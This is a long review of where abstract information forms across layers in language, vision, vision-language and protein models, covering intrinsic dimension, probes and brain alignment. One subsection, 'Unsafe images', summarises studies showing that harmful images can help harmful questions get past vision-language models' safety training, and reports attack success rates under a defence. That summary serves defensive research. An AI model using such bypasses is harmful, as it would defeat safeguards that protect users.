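The evidence for a valley in language models is thin. Valeriani and colleagues describe their work on text as preliminary, and it consists mainly of one run of Llama-2-70B on sentences from film reviews. The intrinsic dimension had three peaks and two minima in that model. Neighbouring sentences shared a sentiment most often at the first minimum, but the rule "choose the minimum" does not specify which of the two to choose. An earlier analysis of GPT-2-XL did not show the second peak that Valeriani and colleagues found in image models.

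The two groups may have found meaning in similar parts of the network but disagreed about whether the dimension was high or low there. In Llama-2-70B, 30% depth (about layer 24 of 80) falls inside the relative depth range where four of Cheng and colleagues' models had their peak. Averaging over tokens and using sentences from a single domain could each change the shape of the dimension curve, and the models also differed.

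Their tests for meaning also measure different things, because a classifier can read a property that is too weak to determine which texts are nearest neighbours. Sentiment could become readable during the peak and then dominate the distances between texts once the dimension has fallen and other differences have shrunk, in which case both studies would be right. Cheng and colleagues' curves are consistent with this, because accuracy stayed high after the peak. The curves show that meaning first becomes easy to read at the peak, but not that the peak is better than the layers just after it.

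In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) tested many more models (28) on multiple-choice questions. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of each feed-forward step's output and of the residual stream. The dimension of the feed-forward outputs showed a clear hump across layers, but only where a model answered well above the baseline. The dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly. They then used the logit lens to find the layer at which the model's preferred answer became correct. On science and mathematics questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the dimension peak.

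This seems to favour the valley, but the logit lens shows when a model is ready to output a letter such as "B", and the model could represent the question's meaning during the peak and select the letter afterwards. Simple arithmetic showed another pattern, with accuracy in the larger Pythia models beginning to rise just after the dimension reached a low point. Joshi and colleagues call all of these relationships correlational.

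Recent work supports Cheng and colleagues' view. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* repeated their tests of syntax and meaning with strictly linear probes on six models from the OPT and Pythia families, and accuracy was again highest around the dimension peak. It also cites a 2026 study by Baroni and colleagues in which the peak marked where models begin to distinguish sentences that look nearly the same but differ in syntactic structure. But these studies share authors and methods with the original one, so they are only partly independent evidence.

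There is good evidence that meaning becomes readable during the peak in language models, but whether it becomes even more prominent in the valley is an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to apply both tests for meaning to the same models and texts, once with averaged vectors and once with last-token vectors.

### Intermediate layers as text representations

Many applications sort, compare or search texts by representing each one as a single vector, called an embedding, usually taken from a language model's last layer. Skean and colleagues tested embeddings from every layer on 32 English tasks from a standard benchmark, such as sorting bank customers' questions by intent, grouping Reddit posts by topic, detecting toxic conversations and judging how similar two sentences are.

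On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement was between 2 and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. The comparison slightly favours the intermediate layers, because it sets the best of many layers against a single fixed one. But chance differences between layers should partly cancel over 32 tasks, and are unlikely to explain a gain of 16%.

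The advantage appeared in three kinds of model. Pythia is an autoregressive transformer, and BERT is a masked one. Mamba also predicts the next token but has no attention. It carries a running summary from each token to the next and updates it as it goes:

s_t = A s_(t−1) + B x_t

where s_t is the summary after token t, x_t is the token's input vector, and A and B are matrices.

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy, which is low when the tokens of a text have similar vectors. It dropped strongly in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, but stayed high throughout BERT and varied much less across Mamba's layers than across Pythia's. They attribute the drop to autoregressive training. An autoregressive model has to filter the preceding text to predict what comes next, while BERT has less need to discard detail because it can use the words on both sides of a token at every layer. They found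 a similar contrast among image models.

Mamba has the same training objective as Pythia but lacks its pronounced drop, so the objective alone cannot be the cause. Measurements within single layers suggest part of the mechanism, since the attention and feed-forward outputs were only mildly compressed and most of the drop appeared when the model added them back to the residual stream. A large component shared by all tokens would produce such a drop even if the smaller differences between them survived.

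Useful middle layers also don't seem to need this kind of compression, since BERT's intermediate layers outperform its last one without it. Among the other measures Skean and colleagues tried, some of the closest matches to task performance in Pythia-410M were measures of robustness to typing errors. They made two copies of each text, introduced random errors into both, and tested whether the copies still had matching vectors. A layer that does well on this test is less sensitive to surface form, which is part of abstraction. In BERT, however, other measures followed performance most closely, so no single label-free measure identified the best layer in both models.

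Skean and colleagues call the drop in entropy a "compression valley", but it is different from the valley that Valeriani and colleagues describe. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, while intrinsic dimension in the other studies compares different texts. In Pythia-410M, intrinsic dimension peaks at layer 12 of 24, in the middle region where prompt entropy is low. The tokens within each text have become similar to one another there, while the texts still differ from each other in many independent ways. The compression valley therefore doesn't count as evidence against a dimension peak.

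### Layers that best predict brain activity

Every test of meaning so far depends on tasks that researchers chose. Brain recordings are a different kind of target, because people listening to a story respond to its meaning without anyone deciding in advance which properties count. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* uses two sets of recordings. In the first, three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains (fMRI). In the second, nine people listened to one 30-minute podcast while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded electrical activity (ECoG).

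The researchers ran the same words through six language models. For every layer, they fitted a linear model that predicts the brain's responses from the activations, and then measured how well the predictions correlated with responses to new material. The best layers were close to the dimension peak:

| Model | Layers | Dimension peak | Best layer for fMRI | Best layer for ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
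| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 (75%) | 8 (67%) | 9 (75%) |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 (63%) | 17 (71%) | 15 (63%) |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 (63%) | 29 (73%) | 24 (60%) |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 (33%) | 4 (33%) | 6 (50%) |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 (50%) | 12 (50%) | 11 (46%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 11 (34%) |

The difference between the two model families makes this more convincing. The dimension peaks later in OPT than in Pythia, and the layers that best predict brain activity also come later. A general advantage of middle layers would not produce this shift. During the training of Pythia-6.9B, the peak moved and settled near the layers that best predict brain activity, so architecture alone cannot explain the agreement.

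The peak in intrinsic dimension also explained the brain results better than next-word prediction, which some neuroscientists regard as the main reason language models resemble the brain. To measure prediction at each layer, the researchers used a refined logit lens that first learns to translate the layer's vectors into the form used by the last layer. Prediction kept improving up to the last layer, while the match to the brain was best in the middle layers. For fMRI, a layer whose intrinsic dimension was one standard deviation higher matched the brain 0.63 standard deviations better, and next-word prediction added nothing once the analysis included dimension. For ECoG, both dimension and prediction had an effect, but the effect of dimension was about four times as large.

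The match was strongest in the frontal and temporal areas that process language. In the primary auditory cortex, which handles sound, the match did not follow the dimension peak. This is expected if the middle layers represent meaning, but it does not show which aspects of meaning they represent.

Other studies have found broadly similar results. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025 and found that intermediate layers usually match brain activity best. The exact depth varies. In one study, LLaMA models matched best in fairly early layers, after which the match declined slowly, while OPT models matched best about three quarters of the way through. There are exceptions, such as the encoder of the speech model Whisper, whose match improved steadily with depth. López-Cardona and colleagues advise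 treating these depth effects as qualitative patterns, because the studies used different recordings, brain regions and methods.

All of this is correlational, so *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* adds an intervention. The researchers fine-tuned a speech model, WavLM-base-plus, so that layer 9 of 12 (75% depth) would predict the fMRI recordings better. They chose this model because its match to the brain had depended mostly on low-level features of sound. After fine-tuning, the layer predicted the recordings better and had a higher intrinsic dimension. The layer also contained more information about meaning, which the researchers measured by using its activations to predict a vector that represents the word being spoken.

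In a control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same layer to imitate the activations of Llama-3-8B. The layer again predicted brain responses better and contained more information about meaning, but its intrinsic dimension did not rise, so these improvements don't require higher dimension. High dimension is also not enough to predict brain responses well. Random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' best layers reached an average correlation with the fMRI responses of only about 0.04, while those layers exceeded 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimension is probably a by-product of learning rich features. They did not run the fine-tuning test on a text model, so for text the link between the peak, meaning and brain responses remains a correlation.

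### Why the last layers become less abstract

In an autoregressive model, a token's vector after the last layer is used only to predict the next token, because no attention steps follow. In a middle layer, the vector can also hold information that the attention steps of higher layers copy into the vectors of later tokens. If the last vector in the Bishkek dialogue still represented the user's claim to be a professor, this would be useful only if it affected the choice between "Germany" and "Kyrgyzstan".

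A language model's vocabulary has many more entries than the final vector it uses to score the next token has numbers, so almost any change to that vector raises or lowers the scores of some tokens. A strong representation of the topic or the speaker's stance in that vector would distort the probabilities wherever it had no bearing on the next word. Training should therefore push the last layers to convert such properties into preferences for particular words and to weaken whatever is left.

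Several measurements fit this account. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it became easier again after the peak to tell which words a sentence contained. In the final layers, a text's neighbours also became more similar to its neighbours in the first layer, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a return to surface information. Joshi and colleagues found that models settle on an answer after the peak, and next-word prediction improves steadily up to the last layer. Both findings agree with this order.

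Comparisons across languages give especially direct evidence of abstraction, because different languages can express the same idea in different words. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study of multilingual models by Zada and colleagues. Representations of the same story in different languages grew more similar until about three quarters of the way through the network, then became less similar. Representations in separate BERT models, each for a single language, also grew more similar up to the later middle layers and were less similar in the last layer. BERT also predicts words but is not autoregressive, so the loss of abstraction at the end of the network is not limited to autoregressive models.

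Valeriani and colleagues compare the whole process to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short summary and then reconstructs the input from it. They developed the comparison for protein and image models. It fits language models less exactly, because they produce the next token instead of reconstructing the text they have just read. But their input and output use the same vocabulary, which may be why the final vectors look more like the first ones.

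This loss may be limited. Cheng and colleagues' classifiers for syntax, meaning, sentiment and toxicity remained accurate up to the last layer, while Skean and colleagues found the last layer clearly worse than the best one. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Only 10 of the 32 tasks in Skean and colleagues' benchmark train a classifier, and the other 22 rely on distances or similarities between vectors. As the model prepares to predict the next token, it could change those distances a great deal and still leave a direction from which a trained classifier can read the property.

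## Do vision models show the same profile?

Language models represent meaning most clearly in their middle layers, and their last layers prepare the next token. In the classical account of image classifiers, early layers detect edges and the last layers detect whole objects. Alain and Bengio found that their linear probes became more accurate with depth, so what an image shows is easiest to read from the last layer. But they studied convolutional networks trained on human labels, and many current vision models are trained in other ways.

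### Supervised image classifiers

In convolutional classifiers, an image's nearest neighbours change later than probe accuracy would suggest. Valeriani and colleagues cite earlier work in which these neighbours changed substantially only in the very last layers, where training forces images of the same class together. A class can therefore become gradually easier for a probe to detect but dominate the distances between images only near the output.

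Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, looked for two image properties other than class in ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify images. At every layer, Sanghavi trained linear probes on the vectors of each image's 196 patches to predict whether a patch contains a boundary and how far away its contents are. The model's training labels specify neither property. Identifying a boundary depends mostly on neighbouring patches, while estimating distance depends on cues from the whole image, such as perspective and the relative size of furniture.

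| Layer | Relative depth | Boundary score | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.456 | 1.127 m |
| 3 | 25% | 0.817 | 1.076 m |
| 5 | 42% | 0.833 | 0.875 m |
| 6 | 50% | 0.832 | 0.878 m |
| 8 | 67% | 0.803 | 0.875 m |
| 12 | 100% | 0.617 | 0.992 m |

The boundary score is the average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every boundary patch above every other patch and about 0.34 if it ranks them at random. Sanghavi concludes that distance peaks at layer 8, two to three layers after boundaries, but the distance probe's error is the same at layers 5 and 8, so the results show a flat stretch and no clear peak. They do support the weaker claim that boundaries emerge before distance, since by layer 3 the boundary probe had made 96% of its total improvement and the distance probe only 20%.

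Both properties weaken in the last layer, where the boundary score is barely above the 0.593 that Sanghavi measured in an untrained copy of the model. The classical picture therefore holds for the property that the labels specify, but other properties can peak in the middle of a supervised classifier too.

Sanghavi also tested whether the model simply carries the distance signal forward. For 20 pairs of images, Sanghavi replaced the component of one image's vectors along the probe's direction with the other's, and measured how far the distance probes at later layers shifted. A change in the middle layers kept 76% of its effect one layer later, while a change in the early layers lost more than 95% of its effect within two layers. The model seems to recompute part of the signal at each layer. The experiment did not measure the effect on the predicted class, so it does not show whether the model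 uses distance to classify images.

### Image GPT

Image GPT learns from images the way a language model learns from text. It shrinks an image, lays out the rows of pixels one after another, and predicts each pixel's colour, out of 512 options, from the pixels before it. Valeriani and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension and the neighbourhood overlap at each layer of three versions, with 76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

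The dimension rose to an early peak of about 25, 28 and 32 in the three models. In the two larger ones it then fell to a minimum of about 22 at around 40% depth and rose again to a second, shallower peak near the output. None of this structure existed before training. As the largest model trained, the first peak formed first, then the minimum deepened, and the second peak appeared last.

Class information was strongest at about 40% depth, which is around layer 19 of 48 in the largest model. At that depth, the share of an image's neighbours with the same label was 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 from the smallest model to the largest, all far above the chance level of 0.003. This share then declined towards the output, and in the largest model the decline almost mirrored the earlier rise.

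Class information peaks where the dimension is low much more clearly in Image GPT than in any language model. This result does not depend entirely on nearest neighbours, because Image GPT's developers had already found class information in its intermediate layers using linear probes.

Valeriani and colleagues also compare the minimum of 22 in Image GPT's intrinsic dimension with the values of 13 to 24 in the last layers of convolutional classifiers. They suggest that the middle layers of Image GPT resemble the last layers of a supervised classifier. The match in dimension is only weak evidence for this, and they propose a direct comparison as future work.

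### Image encoders and autoregressive models

Many vision models are encoders, which turn an image into vectors that other systems can use. In DINOv2, a prominent example, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives a differently altered version of the same image. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2 with the largest Image GPT in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*.

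Acevedo and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of images, each pair showing two different examples of one class, such as two black widow spiders or two accordions. They put one image from each pair in each of two sets. If a layer represents classes well, the two sets should have matching neighbours. For example, if the first spider's nearest neighbour in its set is a scorpion, the second spider should be close to that scorpion's partner. They measured this with the information imbalance, where a lower value means a better match.

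In DINOv2, the imbalance fell steadily to about 0.35 at the last layer. In Image GPT, it fell to a minimum of about 0.65 at 42% depth, then rose to 0.85 at the last layer. With 1,000 pairs, these values correspond to average ranks of about 175, 325 and 425, where chance would give 500. The two models therefore differ both in how well they group images by class and in the depth at which they do it best.

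In a second test, Acevedo and colleagues used photographs with captions. They joined the five captions of each photograph into one text, ran it through the language model DeepSeek-V3, and took the vectors at about 60% depth (around layer 37 of 61). They then looked for the layers of each image model whose neighbours best matched those of the captions. These were again the last layer of DINOv2 and the layers around 40% depth in Image GPT. Predicting the images' neighbours from the captions gave an imbalance of 0.10 for DINOv2 and 0.40 for Image GPT. Predicting the captions' neighbours from the images was harder, with imbalances of 0.30 and 0.60. Two smaller versions of DINOv2 also matched best at the last layer, and replacing DeepSeek-V3 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B led to the same conclusions.

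The choice of 60% came from an experiment on translation. Acevedo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 sentences from novels in English and in one of six other languages, and tested whether a sentence and its translation had matching neighbours. The match was best in the central layers for every language, though it was weaker for Hungarian. English and Italian sentences also predicted each other equally well there, while in the last quarter of the network English was the better predictor. Averaging over 20 tokens gave a closer match than using the last token alone, but the match was best in the central layers either way.

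The best match with captions shows where an image model makes broad categories prominent, but it doesn't show that the model represents the image as a language model would. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. A DINOv2 model and a language model shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 image-text pairs, but 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a large collection, the image model might place a car next to one photographed from the same angle, while the text model places its caption next to one for the same make of car. Pairs of models for the same kind of data still shared 35 to 62% of their neighbours in the large collections.

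Skean and colleagues compared more kinds of training by probing every layer of five vision transformers for the class of an image. Accuracy rose up to the final layers in ViT, which learns from labels, in DINOv2, and in BEiT and MAE, which both learn by filling in hidden patches. The fifth model, AIM, learns by predicting the next patch from those before it. Its accuracy peaked in the intermediate layers, where prompt entropy also dropped, as it does in Pythia.

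### Unfamiliar images

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, question whether the last layer is the best one in encoders. They tested 15 models from four families (ViT, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2) on 18 datasets, including photographs of pets, satellite images and line drawings. Earlier studies usually probed only the residual stream after each layer, but Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points within each layer, including the outputs of the attention step and of each part of the feed-forward step.

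Accuracy was up to ten percentage points higher at the best point than in the residual stream after the last layer. In 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, the best point was inside a feed-forward step, just before its second linear transformation, and it was most often in the last layer. Changing only the layer, and staying in the residual stream, achieved about a third of the possible gain. These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best point using the test results.

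Depth mattered more when the images differed from those in training. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple line drawings, intermediate layers clearly did better than the last one. In another experiment, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clear photographs and tested them on versions with noise, blur or artificial snow. As the corruption got stronger, the best layer moved earlier in the network. This may be because the last layers keep the distinctions that were useful in training and compress the rest.

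This qualifies Skean and colleagues' result, which came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into everyday categories. Vision models still differ from language models when both are probed in the same way. Odonnat and colleagues also probed nine language models, and the best depth in all of them was between 50 and 70% of the way through the network.

### Training objective or kind of data?

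Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training, not the kind of data, causes the peak in the middle of a network, and Acevedo and colleagues suggest something similar. Image GPT and AIM do have such a peak even though they never process text. But Acevedo and colleagues compared only one autoregressive design, Image GPT, with one encoder, DINOv2, and the two differ in much more than their training objective. Image GPT has over four times as many parameters, was trained on different images, and receives them as single pixels at low resolution.

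A model also doesn't need autoregressive training to show the peak. BERT is a masked model, and its intermediate layers outperform its last one. Masked protein models likewise lose information about protein families near the output. BEiT and MAE have a similar objective to BERT, but their accuracy rises through the last layer. Whether a model is autoregressive therefore can't explain all the results.

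A better explanation may be what the last layer has to produce:

| Model | Use of the last layer's output in training | Where class information is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Predicts the class | Last layers |
| DINOv2 | Matches the output for another version of the image | Last layers |
| MAE | Goes to a separate decoder, which fills in hidden patches | Last layers |
| AIMv2 | Goes to a separate decoder, which predicts patches and words | Second half, often the last layer |
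| BEiT | Fills in hidden patches | Last layers |
| Image GPT | Predicts the next pixel | About 40% depth |
| AIM | Predicts the next patch | Intermediate layers |

For a layer that has to output the colour of one pixel, the class of the whole image is useful mainly as a clue to that colour. DINOv2's training favours abstract information instead, because the model's output should stay the same when the image's surface appearance changes. When a separate decoder produces the details, the encoder's last layer can also remain abstract.

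AIMv2 is the most informative case, because its training is autoregressive but a separate decoder makes the predictions. In the version with 307 million parameters, the residual stream after the last layer gave an average accuracy of 79.4% over the 18 datasets. Choosing the best point in the network for each dataset added 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points in a supervised ViT of the same size. These averages show nothing like the steep decline in Image GPT.

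BEiT fits this explanation less well because it has no separate decoder. But it predicts codes that summarise each hidden patch, and these may be more abstract than raw pixels.

Odonnat and colleagues also probed a vision model before and after fine-tuning it to classify a new set of images. When the new images differed a lot from the original training data, probes were most accurate at intermediate layers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily to the last layer. The profile can therefore change with what a network learns to output, even if the architecture and the general kind of data stay the same. The kind of data may also affect the profile, but measuring that would require training the same architecture with the same objective on text and on images, then comparing the profiles.

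### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Usually, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a connector converts these into the format of a language model's token vectors, and the language model processes them together with the question. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) studied seven such models in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*.

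They asked the models to choose what an image shows from ten lettered options. At each layer of the language model, they measured the neighbourhood overlap of the last token's vectors with the image classes. They also varied which letter stood for each class, so that two questions about dogs would not be neighbours merely because they had the same answer letter.

They then tested which layers the models need. For five consecutive layers at a time, they left the image's vectors unchanged and stopped the text tokens from drawing on them. The most harmful place to do this was slightly before the point where neighbours agreed best:

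| Model | Layers in the language model | Highest agreement on class | Most harmful layers to skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 32 | Layer 12 (38%) | Around 8 (25%) |
| OneVision-4B | 36 | Layer 20 (56%) | Around 16 (44%) |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | Layer 16 (50%) | Around 12 (38%) |

The overlap peaked at about 0.9 and later fell below 0.4, as questions with the same answer letter became neighbours instead. On other multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of a linear probe for the answer levelled off at a similar depth and the logit lens improved only later, in the same order as in text models.

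Processing text depends more on the early layers than processing images does. Skipping the first six layers for the image kept average performance above 90% of normal, but performance collapsed when only a few early layers were skipped for text-only input. Palacios and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble pieces of words into concepts, which is unnecessary for an image that an encoder has already processed. The percentages in the table exclude the encoder. LLaVA-7B's encoder has 24 layers, so layer 12 of its language model is about 64% of the way through the whole system.

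Training results point to the same layers. Palacios and colleagues repeated the stage of training in which the language model learns to work with images, but updated only some of its layers. In LLaVA-7B, updating layers 6 to 16 gave 98.9% of the performance of full training, while updating all the other layers instead gave 93.7%. The difference was smaller in OneVision-4B, where layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4% and the rest gave 98.0%.

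They also replaced images with captions and compared the vectors for the two versions of each question. After training, the two versions had similar neighbours in the middle layers, most clearly in layers 16 to 22 of OneVision-4B (44 to 61%) and layers 8 to 13 of InternVL2-8B (25 to 41%).

### Unsafe images

There is little layer-by-layer evidence on whether a model that recognises harmful text also recognises harmful pictures. The existing evidence suggests that the ability does not carry over reliably, although it might be expected to if pictures and captions lead to similar representations.

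*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) examines Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, whose language model has 40 layers. At each layer, the researchers compared how similar two harmless inputs are with how similar a harmless input is to a malicious one. For text, the two similarities separated between about layers 9 and 20 (23 to 50% depth). For inputs with malicious images, they found no significant gap in those layers. But this test compares whole vectors, so it could miss a difference that a probe would find.

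Work on individual neurons supports the distinction between text and images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports between zero and nine visual counterparts to the neurons involved in text safety. The same harmful image can help a harmful question get past a model's safety training but have little effect on refusal when the question is harmless. The researchers infer that the safety mechanism responds mainly to the text.

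Interventions provide weak evidence about depth. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a defence at different layers and compares how often attacks still succeed. In LLaVA-OneVision, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with the defence in layers 16 to 24 (46 to 69% of the way through the 35 layers tested), against 26.8% with it in earlier layers and 23.8% in later ones. The middle layers were also best in Qwen2.5-VL, at 11.5% against 12.1% for early layers and 13.8% for late ones, but the 0.6-point difference between middle and early layers is too small to settle where to intervene. A model may also represent the dangerous content of a picture clearly without connecting it to refusal. Training probes for unsafe images at every layer of both the encoder and the language model would test this directly.

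## Where do they form in protein and DNA models?

The vision results suggest that a model's last layers lose abstract information when they have to produce small details of the input. Protein language models are a good test of this idea because nearly all of them learn to produce single amino acids, and biologists have labelled proteins at every scale, from one amino acid to the shape and ancestry of the whole molecule. If the idea is right, properties of single amino acids should stay easy to read up to the last layer, while properties of whole proteins should become harder to read before it.

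### Proteins as text

Protein language models process sequences written in an alphabet of about 20 letters, one for each kind of amino acid. Biologists call each amino acid in a protein's chain a residue, and most of these models treat each residue as one token. Many layer-by-layer studies use ESM-2, a family of masked models trained with about 15% of the residues hidden, while ProGen2 is a family of autoregressive models. Neither kind is trained with labels for a protein's function or shape.

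A protein's function depends on the three-dimensional shape its chain folds into, so the residues that hold that shape together tend to change less over evolution than the others. A model that can tell what kind of protein it is processing can therefore guess a hidden residue more accurately.

One abstraction researchers look for in these models is remote homology. Two proteins are remote homologs if they descend from a common ancestor and have kept a similar structure, although their sequences have become very different. SCOPe, a database of protein structures, groups proteins into families of close relatives, families into superfamilies, and superfamilies into folds, which are general shapes. Proteins in the same superfamily but different families are remote homologs, and comparing their sequences may not reveal the relationship. In contrast, a protein's composition, meaning how often each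 amino acid occurs in it, is a surface property that anyone can find by counting.

### Remote homology on a plateau

Valeriani and colleagues studied three ESM-2 models in the same way as Image GPT. They ran 25,299 proteins through each model and estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer. The dimension rose to a peak in roughly the first third of the network:

| Model | Layers | Highest intrinsic dimension | Peak ends at about |
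|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 35M | 12 | 20 | Layer 4 (33%) |
| ESM-2 650M | 33 | 25 | Layer 11 (33%) |
| ESM-2 3B | 36 | 32 | Layer 12 (33%) |

The dimension then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the network. It rose again in the last layers, almost to its value at the input. Four other protein models with different designs and training data went through the same three phases.

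Valeriani and colleagues tested for remote homology using 10,256 SCOPe proteins from 288 superfamilies. They measured the neighbourhood overlap with the superfamily labels, excluding members of each protein's own family. The neighbours carried no information about homology at the input. The overlap rose during the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and fell to 0.4 in the last layer.

This is the clearest support for placing abstraction after the dimension peak, although a trained probe might have recognised the superfamily earlier.

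The exact layer also matters less than in Image GPT, where class information had a narrow peak. In the larger ESM-2 models, consecutive layers on the plateau share over 90% of each protein's neighbours, compared with about half in the first 40% of the network. Any layer on the plateau should therefore represent homology about equally well.

Valeriani and colleagues suggest that the height of the plateau reflects the number of ways in which evolution varies related proteins. The height is the same in all three models, although their vectors range in length from 480 to 2,560 numbers. It is also close to the 6 to 12 dimensions that an earlier study found by comparing aligned protein sequences without a neural network.

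In ESM-2 650M, the peak appeared within the first 10,000 training steps, while most of the compression on the plateau happened between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Valeriani and colleagues link this compression to the emergence of abstract information, but at these checkpoints they report only the dimension.

The result is also useful for finding remote homologs. Earlier researchers searched for them by finding nearest neighbours in the last layer of another model, ProtT5, and outperformed methods that compare sequences. Valeriani and colleagues used vectors from a plateau layer instead and improved accuracy by about 6% without further training.

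### Fifteen tasks and thirteen models

Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) tested many more properties in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*. They probed every layer of 13 models, which have between 6 and 36 layers, on 15 tasks. Twelve tasks involve predicting properties of whole proteins, such as a protein's superfamily, solubility, location in the cell, or melting temperature (the temperature at which it loses its shape). The other three involve single residues. Two of these are predicting secondary structure, the local pattern (such as a helix) that a stretch of the chain forms, and the third is predicting whether a residue binds a small molecule.

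For each task and layer, Joeres and colleagues trained a linear probe and a probe that predicts from the ten nearest neighbours. The last layer gave the best linear probe in only 39 of 186 combinations of model and task (21%), and the best nearest-neighbour probe in 30 (16%). On most whole-protein tasks, scores rose steeply over the first few layers, peaked between 10% and 90% depth, and then declined. On residue tasks, scores rose through almost the entire network.

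The results for the 33-layer ESM-2 650M show how the size of the decline depends on the task and the probe. The scores are correlations, for which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Task | Linear probe, best layer | Linear probe, last layer | Neighbour probe, best layer | Neighbour probe, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure (3 classes) | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| Binding of small molecules | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.515 | 0.412 |
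| Superfamily | 0.835 | 0.783 | 0.893 | 0.605 |
| Fold | 0.851 | 0.778 | 0.834 | 0.560 |
| Fluorescence (active or inactive) | 0.815 | 0.435 | 0.621 | 0.511 |
| Melting temperature | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.622 | 0.622 |

Across all models, the last layer gave the best linear probe in only 8 of the 30 residue-level cases and 31 of the 156 whole-protein cases. The two kinds of task differ mainly in how much worse the last layer is than the best one. For linear probes in ESM-2 650M, it is 0.5% worse on secondary structure, a residue-level task, and 9% worse on fold, a whole-protein task.

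The choice of probe matters just as much. From the best layer to the last, the superfamily score falls by 6% with a linear probe and by 32% with a neighbour probe. The larger drop agrees with the fall from 0.8 to 0.4 that Valeriani and colleagues found. In the last layer, a trained classifier can still identify a protein's relatives, but they are often no longer its nearest neighbours. The same may happen in language models.

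A linear probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the property. On one dataset of protein stability, the linear probe for the last layer of ESM-2 650M scored −0.168, while the neighbour probe scored 0.684 on the same activations. The activations contained the information, so the linear probe probably failed because of how it was fitted.

Melting temperature is an exception among the whole-protein tasks, because the last layer gave the best linear probe in 8 of the 13 models. Joeres and colleagues note that melting temperature in this dataset depends strongly on species, which correlates with amino acid composition. Composition is easy to decode from the earliest layers and from the last ones, where the model has to predict an amino acid. The probe may therefore be detecting composition rather than melting temperature itself.

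At the opposite extreme, shallow layers best predict brightness in the fluorescence dataset, which consists of 54,024 mutants of one green fluorescent protein. Yet researchers often predict the effects of mutations from the probabilities that a model assigns to amino acids at its output. Joeres and colleagues suggest that a trained probe may need only the local sequence context found in early layers, while a prediction without labels needs the output. The best depth for the same biological question can therefore depend on the prediction method.

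Autoregressive training does not prevent the decline. Joeres and colleagues report a smaller decline in three of the four autoregressive models than in the masked ones, but this difference does not hold for every task. On the superfamily task, the neighbour probe's score for ProGen2 Small falls from 0.737 to 0.479, a loss of about a third, similar to that in ESM-2 650M. This fits the explanation based on what the last layer produces, because both kinds of model have to output an amino acid or a short string of them.

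### Three experiments on the training objective

Joeres and colleagues suspected that whole-protein tasks peak inside the network because the models never trained on them. They tested this in three experiments.

They first probed each layer for the task the models were trained on. For ESM-2, they hid 15% of the residues in 10,000 proteins and trained linear probes to predict them from each layer's activations. For ProGen2, they cut each protein off at a random point and trained probes to predict the next residue. In both families, the error fell almost steadily with depth, even across layers that became less useful for recognising whole-protein properties.

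They then fine-tuned the 30-layer ESM-2 150M on six other tasks, one at a time, and probed every layer again. Before fine-tuning, scores on whole-protein tasks peaked at intermediate layers. Afterwards, they generally rose through to the last layer, as scores do in an image classifier trained on labels.

Probes were worse at identifying hidden residues in the six models after fine-tuning. The training had shifted the layers away from the original objective and towards the new task.

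Together, these experiments are good evidence that the training objective shapes the depth profile, because the objective changed while the architecture and the proteins stayed the same. However, Joeres and colleagues fine-tuned only one fairly small model. Averaging could also explain the difference between whole-protein and residue tasks. Only the whole-protein tasks use vectors averaged over the chain, which could hide information still present in the last layer at particular residues.

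The mismatch also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. Predicting fluorescence and recognising a fold are both very different from predicting a hidden residue, yet the best layers for fluorescence are shallow and the best layers for fold are relatively deep. Joeres and colleagues acknowledge this and call it the most important question for future work.

### Choosing a layer by measurement

Joeres and colleagues tested whether the geometry of the activations could explain which layer is best for a task, using the same TwoNN estimator of intrinsic dimension and the same neighbourhood overlap measure as Valeriani and colleagues. The intrinsic dimension stayed below 10 for most datasets and layers, and neither measure predicted the best layer. Valeriani and colleagues' rule of choosing a layer where the dimension is low therefore works for remote homology in a broad sample of natural proteins,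 but not as a general way to find the best layer.

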